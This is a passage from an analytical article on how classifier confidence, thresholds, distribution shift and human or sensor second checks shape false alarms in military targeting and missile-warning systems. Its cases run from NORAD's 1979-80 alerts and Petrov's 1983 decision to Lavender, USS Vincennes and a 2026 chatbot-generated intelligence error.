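Engineers also have to decide what counts as a correct detection. The usual test divides the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two cover, and requires at least 50%. If a person is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box of the same size that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically scores only 30%, though it would still be useful to a rescue team. Where no other person could confuse the match, 84% of the detections that failed the overlap test passed a test based on distance.

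Zhang and Su then trained a detector to match its confidence to the overlap test, and its calibration got worse. In the low-contrast images, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. When they trained with the distance test instead, it was 0.071. The error rate depends partly on a definition people choose, as it did when Iron Dome intercepted gunfire.

### How confidence survives when accuracy falls

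Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it receives in use. Snow, new terrain, decoys or a damaged sensor can all cause it. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, as saying that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and test a system.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance footage, reportedly had this problem in Ukraine. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which cites a podcast, Maven's image-recognition software was trained on data from the American war in Afghanistan. It was of little use for monitoring refugee movements when Russia invaded Ukraine, so the programme collected satellite images of Ukraine for further training. The group argues that nobody can rely on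 operators to notice such failures in real time. People did notice this one, but they were tracking refugees and did not have to decide within seconds whether to fire.

Lehmann and colleagues measured the effect under controlled conditions using 16 encoders, programs that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from everyday photographs, and one was untrained, as a baseline. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple softmax classifier on the output of each, using four collections of labelled scenes. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy of all 16.

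| Disturbance | None | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. On undisturbed images, the average calibration error was below 0.04. At level 3 cloud, it reached 0.40 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those trained on photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, the encoders' errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and almost all the encoders were overconfident. Blur increased the error less, and 13 of the 16 encoders were still below 0.2 at level 3.

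Surprisingly, encoders trained on aerial images did worse on aerial images than encoders trained on photographs. Lehmann and colleagues found that the output of the aerial-trained encoders changed less when the image deteriorated. On a scale where 1 means the pattern of outputs stayed the same, they averaged about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the photograph-trained encoders. A classifier that receives nearly the same numbers as before is unlikely to lower its confidence much. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, partly because one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its output changed little. The two groups also differed in size and design, which might explain some of the gap.

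The encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and under level 3 cloud had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A buyer therefore could not have avoided the problem by choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images.

The experiment classified types of landscape rather than weapons, and its disturbances were artificial. Retraining the whole network instead of just the last layer might also give different results. Still, the sensor-noise test resembles a slowly failing camera, and it caused the largest loss of accuracy. The score gives little warning of such a loss if nobody has checked the sensor.

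Shift can also be as subtle as a change of background. Zhang and Su cut people out of low-contrast infrared images and pasted the same pixels into high-contrast ones, then did the reverse. To allow for the effect of pasting, they compared the results with transplants between images of the same kind. A high-contrast background raised the detector's confidence by an average of 0.15 in 44 cases, and a low-contrast background lowered it by an average of 0.11 in 36. The samples are small, but both effects were in the direction the researchers had predicted. The same person could therefore score 0.60 in one place, below a threshold of 0.7, and 0.75 in another, above it.

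A small change in scores can greatly change the false-alarm rate, even if the threshold stays the same. In the bell-curve system from the worked example, if snow-covered ground raises every harmless score by 1, false alarms become 43 times as frequent, just as they would if the threshold were lowered from 4 to 3.

An enemy can look for the changes to a classifier's input that cause the worst errors. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image classifier label it a speed-limit sign. Tests with random snow or cloud are a poor measure of how a classifier will handle such attacks.

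### Why an update changes the threshold

Retraining a network changes its weights, and therefore the score it gives every object. A threshold chosen for the old network then has no particular meaning for the new one, even if the new one is better.

An update that improves a classifier can still cause more false alarms if operators don't change the threshold. Suppose a network's logits follow the bell curves of the worked example, with harmless objects centred on 0, attacks centred on 5 and a standard deviation of 1. In a new version, attacks are centred on 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.25. This separates the two groups slightly better, by 5.2 standard deviations instead of 5. But if operators keep the threshold at 4, false alarms rise from 32 to about 690 per million harmless objects. Raising the threshold to 5 brings them back to 32, and the new version then detects 88% of attacks,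 compared with 84% for the old one.

An accuracy test might not reveal that replacing one detector with another has changed the confidence scores. Zhang and Su trained the same detector once on their original images and once on copies in which they had randomly altered the brightness of each small block. The first version scored 0.928 on a standard measure of detection accuracy and the second scored 0.925, but their calibration errors in low-contrast images were 0.073 and 0.049.

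Calibration also depends on the amount of training data. When Lehmann and colleagues trained their classifiers on 1% of the available data instead of 75%, the ranking by accuracy stayed fairly similar (correlation 0.75), but the ranking by calibration changed much more (correlation 0.28). Calibration was worst with little data. Armed forces have few recorded examples of many kinds of attack, so their classifiers may be poorly calibrated for the same reason. Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permission to fire should lapse when its software version changes, which would at least force somebody to review the threshold.

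### Recalibrating the scores

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, *T*. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples. With two classes and *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Objects keep the same ranking by score, so the receiver operating characteristic curve doesn't change. Recalibration makes the score a better estimate of the probability that the classifier is right, which helps whoever chooses the threshold.

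Temperature scaling is also an update to the system. If operators keep a threshold of 0.9 after engineers have applied *T* = 2, only objects that would have scored at least about 0.988 before the change will pass. False alarms fall, but the system misses more attacks, and operators may not know why.

Lehmann and colleagues fitted *T* on 400 undisturbed images for each collection, because a user would rarely have labelled examples of the disturbance in advance. This improved calibration on undisturbed images but not under cloud. For the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error at level 3 went from 0.400 to 0.403. Even without a shift, one value of *T* may not suit every scene. In Zhang and Su's infrared images, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.072 where contrast was low, but raised it from 0.068 to 0.083 where contrast was high.

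More elaborate methods gave mixed results. Lehmann and colleagues averaged the scores of five separately trained classifiers, which helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but for one encoder it reduced the calibration error by 0.026 at level 3 and increased it by 0.027 at level 5. A Gaussian-process classifier, which computes a range of plausible functions instead of a single one, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of programs that locate objects in three dimensions, reports that ensembles, which average several models, calibrated poorly and lost accuracy even on familiar data. Its own refinement of temperature scaling calibrated the programs' uncertainty about an object's position, size and orientation better than the ordinary version did in almost all cases.

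Labelled examples from the new conditions would let engineers fit a better correction, much as the new images of Ukraine were meant to help Maven. Zhang and Su note that engineers must recalibrate in this way whenever the threshold or the conditions change. For a new type of missile, engineers may not have any labelled examples until it is used in an attack.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A system can also pass an object to a person when the classifier's confidence is low. This works only if the wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Lehmann and colleagues withheld the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measured the accuracy of the rest. This raised accuracy on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the disturbances grew worse. For the most overconfident encoders under heavy sensor noise, the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

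The alternative, called out-of-distribution detection, is to measure how unusual the input is, whatever the classifier's confidence. Researchers usually grade such a detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, according to the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025). An area of 0.95 means that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one 95% of the time. Lehmann and colleagues consider detectors that examine the encoder's output more promising than those that rely on softmax scores, but did not test whether they improve calibration.

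However, a classifier can still be right about an unusual input. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes classifiers trained on simulated images from synthetic-aperture radar, which builds detailed images from the echoes that a moving antenna collects. The researchers tested the classifiers on other simulated images, real radar images, real images taken from a different angle, pictures unrelated to radar, and random noise. How unusual a data set appeared was a poor guide to whether a classifier still worked on it. A system that abstained on every unusual input would therefore refuse some objects it could classify well and accept others that it could not.

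Weather is easier to prepare for because engineers can simulate it. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides six detectors, simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, and test sets that mix the weather conditions, so researchers can compare methods for catching errors.

Abstention also works only if someone can take over the decision. If a sandstorm makes the classifier refer 100 objects a minute to an operator who can review only 12, the other 88 get whatever default the designers chose. In veto mode, the system must treat an abstention as an order to hold fire, or it would shoot at the objects it could not classify. An enemy who knows this can try to make real missiles hard to classify so that the system holds fire.

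### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, can guarantee an error rate without assuming a bell curve or a calibrated score. In its simplest form, engineers collect the scores of *n* harmless objects and set the threshold at the highest. If the next harmless object comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the threshold. With 999 harmless examples, the false-alarm probability is one in 1,000.

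Guaranteeing a rate of one false alarm in a million requires 999,999 harmless examples. The guarantee does not limit missed attacks, and a very high threshold may miss many of them.

A fuller version produces a list of classes that the system cannot rule out. Engineers choose an error rate they can tolerate, such as 1%, and use labelled examples to set the score below which the system rules out a class. The true class is then on the list at least 99% of the time. Engineers might allow a weapon to fire only if "missile" is the only class on the list.

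That 99% applies to all objects together, so false alarms can still outnumber real threats when threats are rare. Among the 41,000 friendly sorties and nine threatening missiles of the 2003 campaign in Iraq, a 1% error rate would allow about 410 lists that omit the true class. If a tenth of those lists named only "missile", there would be 41 false missile classifications, more than four times the number of real missiles.

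The argument also assumes that the new object is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which requires it to resemble the calibration data closely enough. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. If harmless scores follow the earlier bell curve and new terrain raises them all by 1, about 18 harmless objects in 1,000 will pass a threshold that only 1 in 1,000 passed before. The guarantee fails even though the calculation hasn't changed. Lehmann and colleagues mention conformal prediction as an established method but did not test it. Decoys are an even harder case, because an enemy designs them after seeing how the defence behaves.

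### Lavender and the moving cutoff

Lavender is an Israeli military program that, according to press reports, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of its reported users described how changing the cutoff changed the number of people marked. The program was used to select targets, not to respond to an attack within seconds, and people reportedly authorised the strikes.

The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published the account in April 2024. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover describes the sources as anonymous Israeli intelligence officials and says the program was trained to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's article is not independent confirmation.

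In a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one source said the system had produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, but that the number kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broader, the source said, the machine began returning civil defence personnel and police officers.

This could mean that the army lowered the cutoff on an existing score, which would add people whose data resembled a militant's less closely. It could instead mean that the army widened the definition of a militant, which would change what the score measured. The remark about police officers fits a wider definition better, while "the bar" suggests a cutoff. Either change would have marked more people without any new evidence about them.

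Nover also gives a reported error rate of 10%. An error rate measured at one cutoff does not hold at another, so we can't assume that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. In an invented example, a strict cutoff marks 20,000 people, 10% of whom are not militants. Lowering the cutoff adds 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, 40% of whom are not militants. The overall error rate rises to about 24%, or 8,800 people.

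In its reply to the Guardian, the Israeli army (IDF) denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It added that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. An Israeli spokesman, Shoshani, repeated publicly that the database was meant to aid human analysis. UPI (2024) found it unclear what distinction he was drawing, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

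Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the software's documentation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, interprets Lavender as supervised classification, in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds people who match. But a database with fixed search rules could do that too. If the army is right, Lavender had no learned score to which a cutoff could apply, though a wider search would still have returned more names.

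The accounts also conflict on how carefully people checked the results. In the +972 article, which Longreads (2024) excerpts, one source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Iron Dome's crew had five seconds because a missile was incoming, but this source faced no such deadline. The number of names may have contributed to the short checks. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while half an hour each would take 18,500. A lower cutoff adds names, so it leaves less time to check each one unless the army assigns more analysts or accepts fewer strikes.

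## Second checks by independent sensors and human operators

A check on an alarm is a second threshold. A radar operator applies one when reviewing a track that a computer has labelled hostile, as did an Israeli source who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender flagged. If a case must pass both thresholds before force is used, the second can stop errors that the first missed. It will stop few of them if whatever misled the first check also misleads the second.

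### What a second sensor adds

Suppose two sensors watch the same patch of sky, and each wrongly reports a threat in one of every 1,000 harmless cases. If their errors are independent, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely, and they agree on a false threat once in a million cases. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a shared clock, power supply or data processor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With *q* for each sensor's error probability and β for the shared fraction, both are wrong together with probability

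β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

The first term is 10 in a million and the second is just under 1 in a million, so the sensors agree falsely about 11 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If the shared fraction is 10%, the ratio is about 100.

Extra sensors do little to reduce the first term. The table is based on the assumptions that each sensor detects 95% of attacks, that sensors miss attacks independently of one another, and that a shared fault affects every sensor.

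| Rule for raising the alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms per million cases, all errors independent | False alarms per million cases, 1% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 95% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 90% | 1 | 11 |
| Two of three sensors | 99% | 3 | 13 |
| All three sensors | 86% | 0.001 | 10 |

If sensors err independently, requiring three to agree instead of two makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. If 1% of errors are shared by all the sensors, adding the third hardly reduces false alarms and causes the system to miss more real attacks. Shared errors also limit the benefit of better sensors. Cutting each sensor's error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 makes chance agreements between two sensors a hundred times rarer, but shared errors only ten times rarer.

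Shared errors also make a second alarm weaker evidence of a threat. A second alarm from an independent sensor of this quality has a likelihood ratio of 950, but the ratio drops to about 87 if 1% of errors are shared. If one observed object in a million is a real threat, the probability of a threat after two alarms is 47% when the sensors are independent and less than 8% with that small overlap. A commander who combines the alarms as if such overlapping sensors were independent will be far too confident. This may have happened when two Patriot batteries identified Lieutenant White's F/A-18 the same way.

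If the second sensor detects nothing, that is evidence against an attack. A sensor that detects 95% of attacks misses one in 20, so detecting nothing divides the odds of an attack by about 20. It is much stronger evidence against a supposed mass attack, because a working satellite is very unlikely to miss 200 missiles. Unnoticed faults limit the strength of this evidence, as they do for a positive signal. If the chance of such a fault is 1 in 1,000, detecting nothing can lower the odds by a factor of at most about 1,000.

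### How NORAD staged its decisions

In 1980 the American missile-warning network used satellites to detect the infrared radiation of burning rocket motors and ground radars to track the missiles themselves. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this pairing a fundamental feature of the design. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, they share few errors. A cloud that reflects sunlight into an infrared sensor, for example, does not produce a radar track. The satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but confirmation would take several minutes more, until the northern radars picked up the missiles from the Soviet Union.

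Four command posts monitored the data: NORAD's in Colorado; that of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar, Pave Paws, sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed all the data and sent the results to the other three posts. Those posts could therefore compare the direct data on submarine-launched missiles with NORAD's analysis.

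Officers judged doubtful data in up to three conference calls, each with a higher threshold than the last. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at the four posts compared their evidence, and NORAD's commander decided whether there might be a threat. If so, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. The third, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the calls over 18 months.

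| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine calls averaged about four a day in 1979 and 12 a day in 1980, a rise the senators did not explain. Each call followed either a real physical event detected by a sensor or a change in how the sensors were set up. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground produced similar signals.

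*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences instead of four, adding one on 6 June 1980. Four is probably right, because a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reported that officers had kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference.

Two of the four conferences were about real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. When the Pentagon woke William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union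 fired four submarine missiles in an exercise near the Kuril Islands. The possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

The other two began in NORAD's own computers. NORAD officials told the senators that a computer or communications device sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records. That would make three to five such errors in the 18 months, two of which reached a threat assessment conference. By comparison, some 3,850 display conferences led to only two threat assessment conferences over real objects. The numbers are small and the rate of computer errors is a guess, but the stages seem to have filtered the sensors' false alarms far better than the computers' errors. The formula for common causes would suggest this, because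 an error in the computer that combines the sensors' data enters after the sensors have been checked against each other.

### The test data of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the alternate command centre showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulation designed to look like a real attack, and nothing in the pattern itself would have shown that it was false. Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in the history *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the simulated strike was aimed at the American command system and nuclear forces.

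Direct links to the sensors helped officers dismiss a false alarm at NORAD, which Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a report attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected nothing. The satellites were also working normally and had registered no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds, and a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. Because the officers knew that the sensors were working, the lack of detections was strong evidence that there was no attack.

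By then at least ten fighter aircraft had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Forden adds that crews in the underground launch centres of the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Brown assured Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Both accounts can be true if the missile crews heard the warning but got no order to change their status. Brown conceded that "mistakes were made" and wrote that the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft were under review.

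Newspapers reported that somebody had caused NORAD's false alarm by loading the wrong tape, and Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still attributes it to a technician who inserted a training tape. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that after four months of tests investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

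NORAD had recognised the risk of running tests on the live system and had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the government built a separate test centre for $16 million. This removed one common cause of failure, the computer used for both exercises and real warnings.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

The alarm of June 1980 had the opposite pattern. NORAD's own screens were correct, and those at the other command posts were wrong.

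NORAD continually sent the other posts a test message to show them that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. An integrated circuit, which the press priced at 46 cents, failed in the device that assembled these messages and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see what the other posts were receiving, because their own screens got data by another route and none displayed the outgoing messages.

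The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, records that the first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the alternate centre's showed 9,000. Nobody acted on these readings. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC had nevertheless ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

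Over the next ten minutes, the false data spread. SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display then showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which ended 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC stood down a minute later. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off under the conference procedure even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. According to the National Security Archive, it stayed in the air for several hours.

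According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers were convinced within minutes that there was no attack because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The senators report that the Pentagon's officer called the higher-level conference largely to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. The conference is therefore weaker evidence that officers believed the warning than its place in the table might suggest.

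The memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, contain a more frightening account. In it, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but that alarm started shortly before 9 a.m. The hour and the jump in numbers fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 fairly well. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story, so he may have mixed up the two alarms.

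On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error came back. A program installed to catch the error did not recognise it immediately, and SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD's staff at once declared they had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. A contractor later blamed the chip, but NORAD could not make it fail in further tests.

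The repairs made the second check more independent of the first. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, added software that compared each message with the data behind it, and replaced the test message with one that had no field for the number of missiles. SAC changed its threshold for alerting the bomber force. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

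The old rule had a reasonable basis. Brown (1980) explained to the president in *False Missile Alerts* that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, as it had in the 1950s and 1960s, so bombers on the ground had to be ready to escape. Their alert status had to rise at any warning, however unlikely, because missiles might arrive before a second check was complete. Starting an engine takes few resources and can be reversed, which allows a low threshold. But after engines were started on false warnings twice in four days, the Air Force decided that a comparison taking seconds was worth the delay.

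How dangerous these alarms were depends on which outcome is being judged. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in June 1980. In 1985, GAO officials told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators meant a nuclear launch and the GAO officials may have meant the alert measures, so the two statements do not quite contradict each other. The records support the senators' view about a launch, since officers recognised the errors within minutes and never called the conference that would have included the president.

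The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, replies that the circumstances were favourable. The same alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious dispute with Moscow might have made officers more willing to launch the bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise notes that tensions were low in November 1979, so officers were sceptical from the start. Chance also helped in June 1980, because the random 2s looked little like a real attack. Sagan also objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the organisation that had let one component's error reach the bomber crews.

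### Five missiles in September 1983

One man checked the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 against his idea of how a war would begin. The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had become operational the year before. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, from orbits that took them almost a tenth of the way to the Moon, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite, and the system reported several launches.

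Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the bunker that monitored the satellites. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. Forden quotes him as explaining that people "don't start it with only five missiles", and says he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Unlike in the American cases, Forden mentions no Soviet forces that had begun to prepare.

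Petrov's reasoning, which needed no second sensor, amounts to a likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that one American attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Five missiles would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack, even though the satellite reported each missile as real.

But Petrov's check used the satellite's own count of launches. Forden points out that if the glint had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. The check also assumed that an enemy would launch many missiles at once, whereas the Russian officers who worried about the Norwegian rocket in 1995 feared an attack that would begin with a single missile. Petrov was right, but the same reasoning would have misled him if a real attack had begun with only a few missiles.

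The account of his thinking comes from interviews he gave to the press. Forden suggests that Soviet commanders may also have held back because they did not want to start a war on the basis of a warning from a new and unusual system. The Soviet Union apparently addressed the technical problem by launching further satellites into geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the Earth, to view the missile fields from a second angle. Satellites at different angles have different errors, so sunlight that blinds one is unlikely to blind the other at the same moment.

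Later in the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that made retaliation depend on several conditions. According to the National Security Archive, these included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If the conditions were met, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that transmitted launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Requiring both conditions sets a high threshold, because a broken cable that cuts off contact with the leaders cannot imitate nuclear explosions. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was still uneasy about Perimeter because it relied so heavily on automation and so few people.

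### The operator's own threshold

A human operator should be thought of as another detector, who also misses some threats, raises some false alarms and needs a certain amount of evidence before agreeing that a threat is real. Brown treated operators as infallible when he told Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, "no matter how they are generated".

Suppose two operators see the same screen and are equally good at telling real alarms from false ones, but disagree about how often the machine's alarms are real. Each operator's reading of the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the alarm is false and on 2 when it is real. Suppose too that accepting a false alarm and rejecting a real one do equal harm. The operator who believes that 90% of alarms are real should accept any reading above about −0.1, which means accepting 54% of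 the false alarms and rejecting only 2% of the real ones. The operator who believes that 10% are real should accept only readings above about 2.1, and will therefore accept 2% of the false alarms but reject 54% of the real ones.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In this model, an operator can show this bias by holding the first operator's belief when only 10% of alarms are real. Out of 100 alarms, that operator would accept about 49 of the 90 false ones and nearly all of the 10 real ones. Only 17% of the accepted alarms would be real, compared with 10% before the check.

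In a worse form, the operator stops looking at the evidence. The two bell curves then coincide, so human approval adds delay but no information. The Center for Naval Analyses described something similar in the F/A-18 case, saying that the operator had not scrutinised the information independently. Patriot's veto mode makes deference even easier, because the system fires if the operator does nothing.

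The opposite error is the habit of ignoring a system that often gives false alarms. This is reasonable at first, since someone who has sat through hundreds of false alarms should require strong evidence before believing the next one. In peacetime, the sceptical operator in the example is the better judge. But when war breaks out, most alarms are real, and if the operator keeps the old threshold, more than half of the real attacks get no response.

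American officials worried about complacency over false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one. Forden says that many officers took the alarm of 3 June 1980 less seriously than the one seven months earlier. That could be a sign of complacency, or of good judgement, since the numbers on the screens made no sense. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack preceded by stray data, and noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone knew the data were wrong.

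These episodes show that both tendencies exist, but not how often operators lean one way or the other, because inquiries follow accidents. When an operator accepts a correct alarm without checking it, nobody investigates, although the lapse is the same as in a fatal case. The two tendencies also do not cancel each other out, because the same crew may be sceptical of a type of alarm that has often been wrong and defer to the computer about a type it has never seen before.

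One possible remedy is to have operators interpret the raw track before they see the computer's label, which would make their errors less dependent on the machine's. A crew with five seconds to decide does not have time for this. For such a crew, an automatic comparison with a second sensor is probably more useful, with people deciding beforehand what should happen when the sensors disagree.

### USS Vincennes

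Human operators can also replace correct data with false data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

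The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily, but men in the combat information centre told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code, but an operator reported a military one, which the Navy's investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The crew had sent warnings by radio and got no answer.

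The investigators attributed the false reports to stress and to what they called "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious tendency to make the data fit what the crew expected. The displays also made such errors harder to catch, because altitude appeared as a number on a small screen and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

The captain received what sounded like several pieces of evidence: a military code, a descent and no reply to the warnings. The first two were human errors, probably a common-cause failure in which the crew's belief that a fighter was coming led to both. If each report was wrong in one case out of 20 and the errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 400 cases. But if the same belief leads to both errors, the second report adds little to the first.

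In the case of flight 752, the Tor operator's display gave the wrong direction, and a second source of data might have corrected him. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, had the correct data in front of them. Another person checking would have helped only if they had read the altitude themselves instead of listening to the others.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A report that reaches many readers may seem to have passed many checks. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed that September, citing people familiar with the incident.

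Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a summary of CNN's reporting, describes how the error occurred. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had obtained information about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined open-source material with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

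The military began to plan an interception, and four sources told CNN that preparations were well advanced. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the operation, when they found that an analyst had used AI to write it and that the chatbot had made a mistake. The accounts leave out who first became suspicious and why.

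The analyst should have been the first to check the claim. Using AI again to put it into the format of a standard intelligence report could not test it, and probably made the error harder to catch. Officers are used to assuming that the writer of such a report has weighed the sources, so the format raised the likelihood ratio they gave the claim without adding any evidence. The officers who then accepted the report all relied on the same unverified answer, so their agreement, like that of the Vincennes crew, was not independent confirmation.

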